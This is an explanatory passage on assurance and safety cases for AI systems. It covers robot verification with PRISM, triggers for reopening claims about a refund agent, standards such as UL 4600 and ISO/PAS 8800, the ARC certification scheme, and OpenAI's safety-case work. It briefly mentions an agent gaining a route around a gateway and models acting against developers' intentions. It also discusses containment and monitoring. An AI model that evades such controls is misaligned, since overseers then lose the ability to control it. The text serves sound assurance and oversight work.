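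The researchers verified the design with two tools. One checked every state in a model of the layer and proved that the layer can never get stuck. The other, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, a plugin reruns PRISM and rebuilds the assurance argument, which makes one claim for each property and uses the PRISM result as evidence. A change to the robot model would therefore not update the argument until someone saved the property file again.

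Automation prevents copying errors, but it can't ensure that a formula matches the claim beside it. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in that mode during a warning. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down for the tenth would satisfy it. A separate check, written for the other tool, tests whether each reading leads to the right speed. An assurance argument that relied on the PRISM formula alone would overstate the evidence.

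After release, monitors would check the assumptions behind each claim and track a confidence score. If an assumption failed or the score fell below a set minimum, such as 0.95, the software would mark the claim as reopened. After an update, engineers would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance for safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, and engineers still manually add the labels that link claims to monitors. The robot model has no learned component.

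### What should reopen a case

The shop can derive many of its triggers from the argument itself.

| Event | What to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or prompt | Sub-claim about the agent | The 3,000 checks apply to the old version |
| A new tool or policy | Sub-claims about the agent and the layer | The agent may behave differently or gain a route around the gateway |
| Staff handle more than 5% of requests | Top claim | Agent and staff errors could together exceed 0.2% |
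| One refund of $500 or more without staff approval | Sub-claim about the layer, and the top claim | A single case disproves both |
| At least 19 wrong payments in 6,000 requests | Top claim | A system exactly at the limit would have this many only about 4% of the time |

A change in conditions can matter even when it causes no failures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives the example of a data shift that invalidates the calibration of a monitor's threshold. The system may still be safe, but the old measurements no longer support the threshold.

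*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes different responses depending on what has changed. If the robot's behaviour has drifted, the operator restricts what it may do. If its surroundings have changed, the operator must recertify it for the new conditions or revise its operational domain. A single bad reading doesn't lower the robot's certified score until a repeat or a check of the measurement confirms it, because otherwise sensor faults would gradually remove all its permissions. A confirmed failure becomes a compulsory scenario in the next certification test.

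A robot also shouldn't always stop at once when its permission is withdrawn. If it is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, it should first return the patient to a supported position. Eide and Holt have not tested these rules on real or simulated robots, and they leave people with operational data to set the thresholds.

### What the standards require

UL 4600 covers autonomous products that move without human supervision, such as driverless cars and trucks. Its third edition, from March 2023, was still the latest in June 2026. The standard lists topics that a safety case must address, but according to UL, it doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and UL expects design teams to add topics of their own. The case must also cover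 outside services that affect safety, so a robotaxi company that relies on remote staff would have to include their work.

IEC (2023) describes ISO/IEC 25059, the AI-system companion to ISO/IEC 25010, as a source of consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality and as a list for checking whether a set of requirements is complete. A team could use it to notice that it has no robustness requirement, but would have to decide for itself how robust the agent should be. The 2023 edition is the first, and voting on ISO's draft of a second edition closed in June 2026.

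ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It adds to the existing standards on vehicle faults and on hazards that arise without a fault, and calls for an assurance argument about the AI elements. Developers derive the requirements for those elements from the vehicle's safety goals. BSI, the British standards body, distributes a separate document on automated driving, which gives guidance on design, testing and the period after release. This document exempts systems already in use or development when it came out.

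EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, summarises the European aviation regulator's approach to AI. Applicants must show that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, that the training data represent that domain, and that someone will monitor performance after release. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. An aviation organisation's AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

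| Document | Latest version | Main requirement | Numerical safety target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | A safety case | None |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | First edition, June 2023, with a second in draft | Consistent terms for quality requirements | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | An assurance argument for the AI elements | None |
| EASA's AI guidance | Issue 2, March 2024, with Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Evidence in proportion to risk | None in its summary |

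The existing limits on aircraft failures still apply even though EASA's summary gives no number, because EASA states that AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

According to *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), software agents like the refund agent have no comparable standard for testing before release. The paper proposes a certificate for one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The test scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. In a pilot, these scenarios covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around imagined users. The improvement over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction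 for multiple comparisons. The researchers withheld 30% of the ontology to avoid circular results, so coverage might be higher in practice. Still, a certificate should state which requirements the scenarios left out.

### ARC's three layers for robots

Unlike these standards, ARC, the scheme that ARC-2 extends, does propose numerical thresholds. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that being able to do a task doesn't give a robot permission to do it. They want separate answers to three questions:

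- **Model:** does the AI model respect physical safety limits in tests?
- **Whole robot:** does an independent assessment find it capable enough for this kind of work?
- **Permission:** may this robot do this task at this site?

One example uses invented test results for a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The results average 857 out of 1,000, but the robot scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. It therefore gets only conditional approval and starts under supervision. A pass mark based on the average would have hidden this weakness.

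To work more independently, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved serious incident. Over exactly 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently, a robot whose average intervention rate is twice the limit would meet the limit in 41% of trials, while a robot whose average rate equals the limit would exceed it in 26%. A longer trial would distinguish the two robots more reliably.

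Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed proposals that nobody has validated. Only the model tests have results so far. In a 2025 Google DeepMind benchmark, every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated physical constraints at least 30% of the time, though newer models may do better. This result supports checking more than the model, but it doesn't show that ARC's other two layers would prevent accidents. Wybe Labs, the company behind ARC, wrote the proposals for both of those layers.

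### Safety cases at OpenAI

AI developers have begun to work towards safety cases for their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

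An assurance case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished product because the model keeps changing. Test results from the first week may not apply to the model in the fourth week. Much of the case therefore has to rest on containment and monitoring, and on repeating tests as training continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards that such a case could draw on. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, runs alignment tests and monitors the models closely while staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. Two days earlier, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin assessing the alignment of OpenAI's models, along with its safeguards and monitoring systems.

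Nobody has yet shown how much these measures reduce incidents. Assessors could start by testing individual claims. For example, they could plant simulated violations and compare the share the monitors catch with the share assumed in the safety case.
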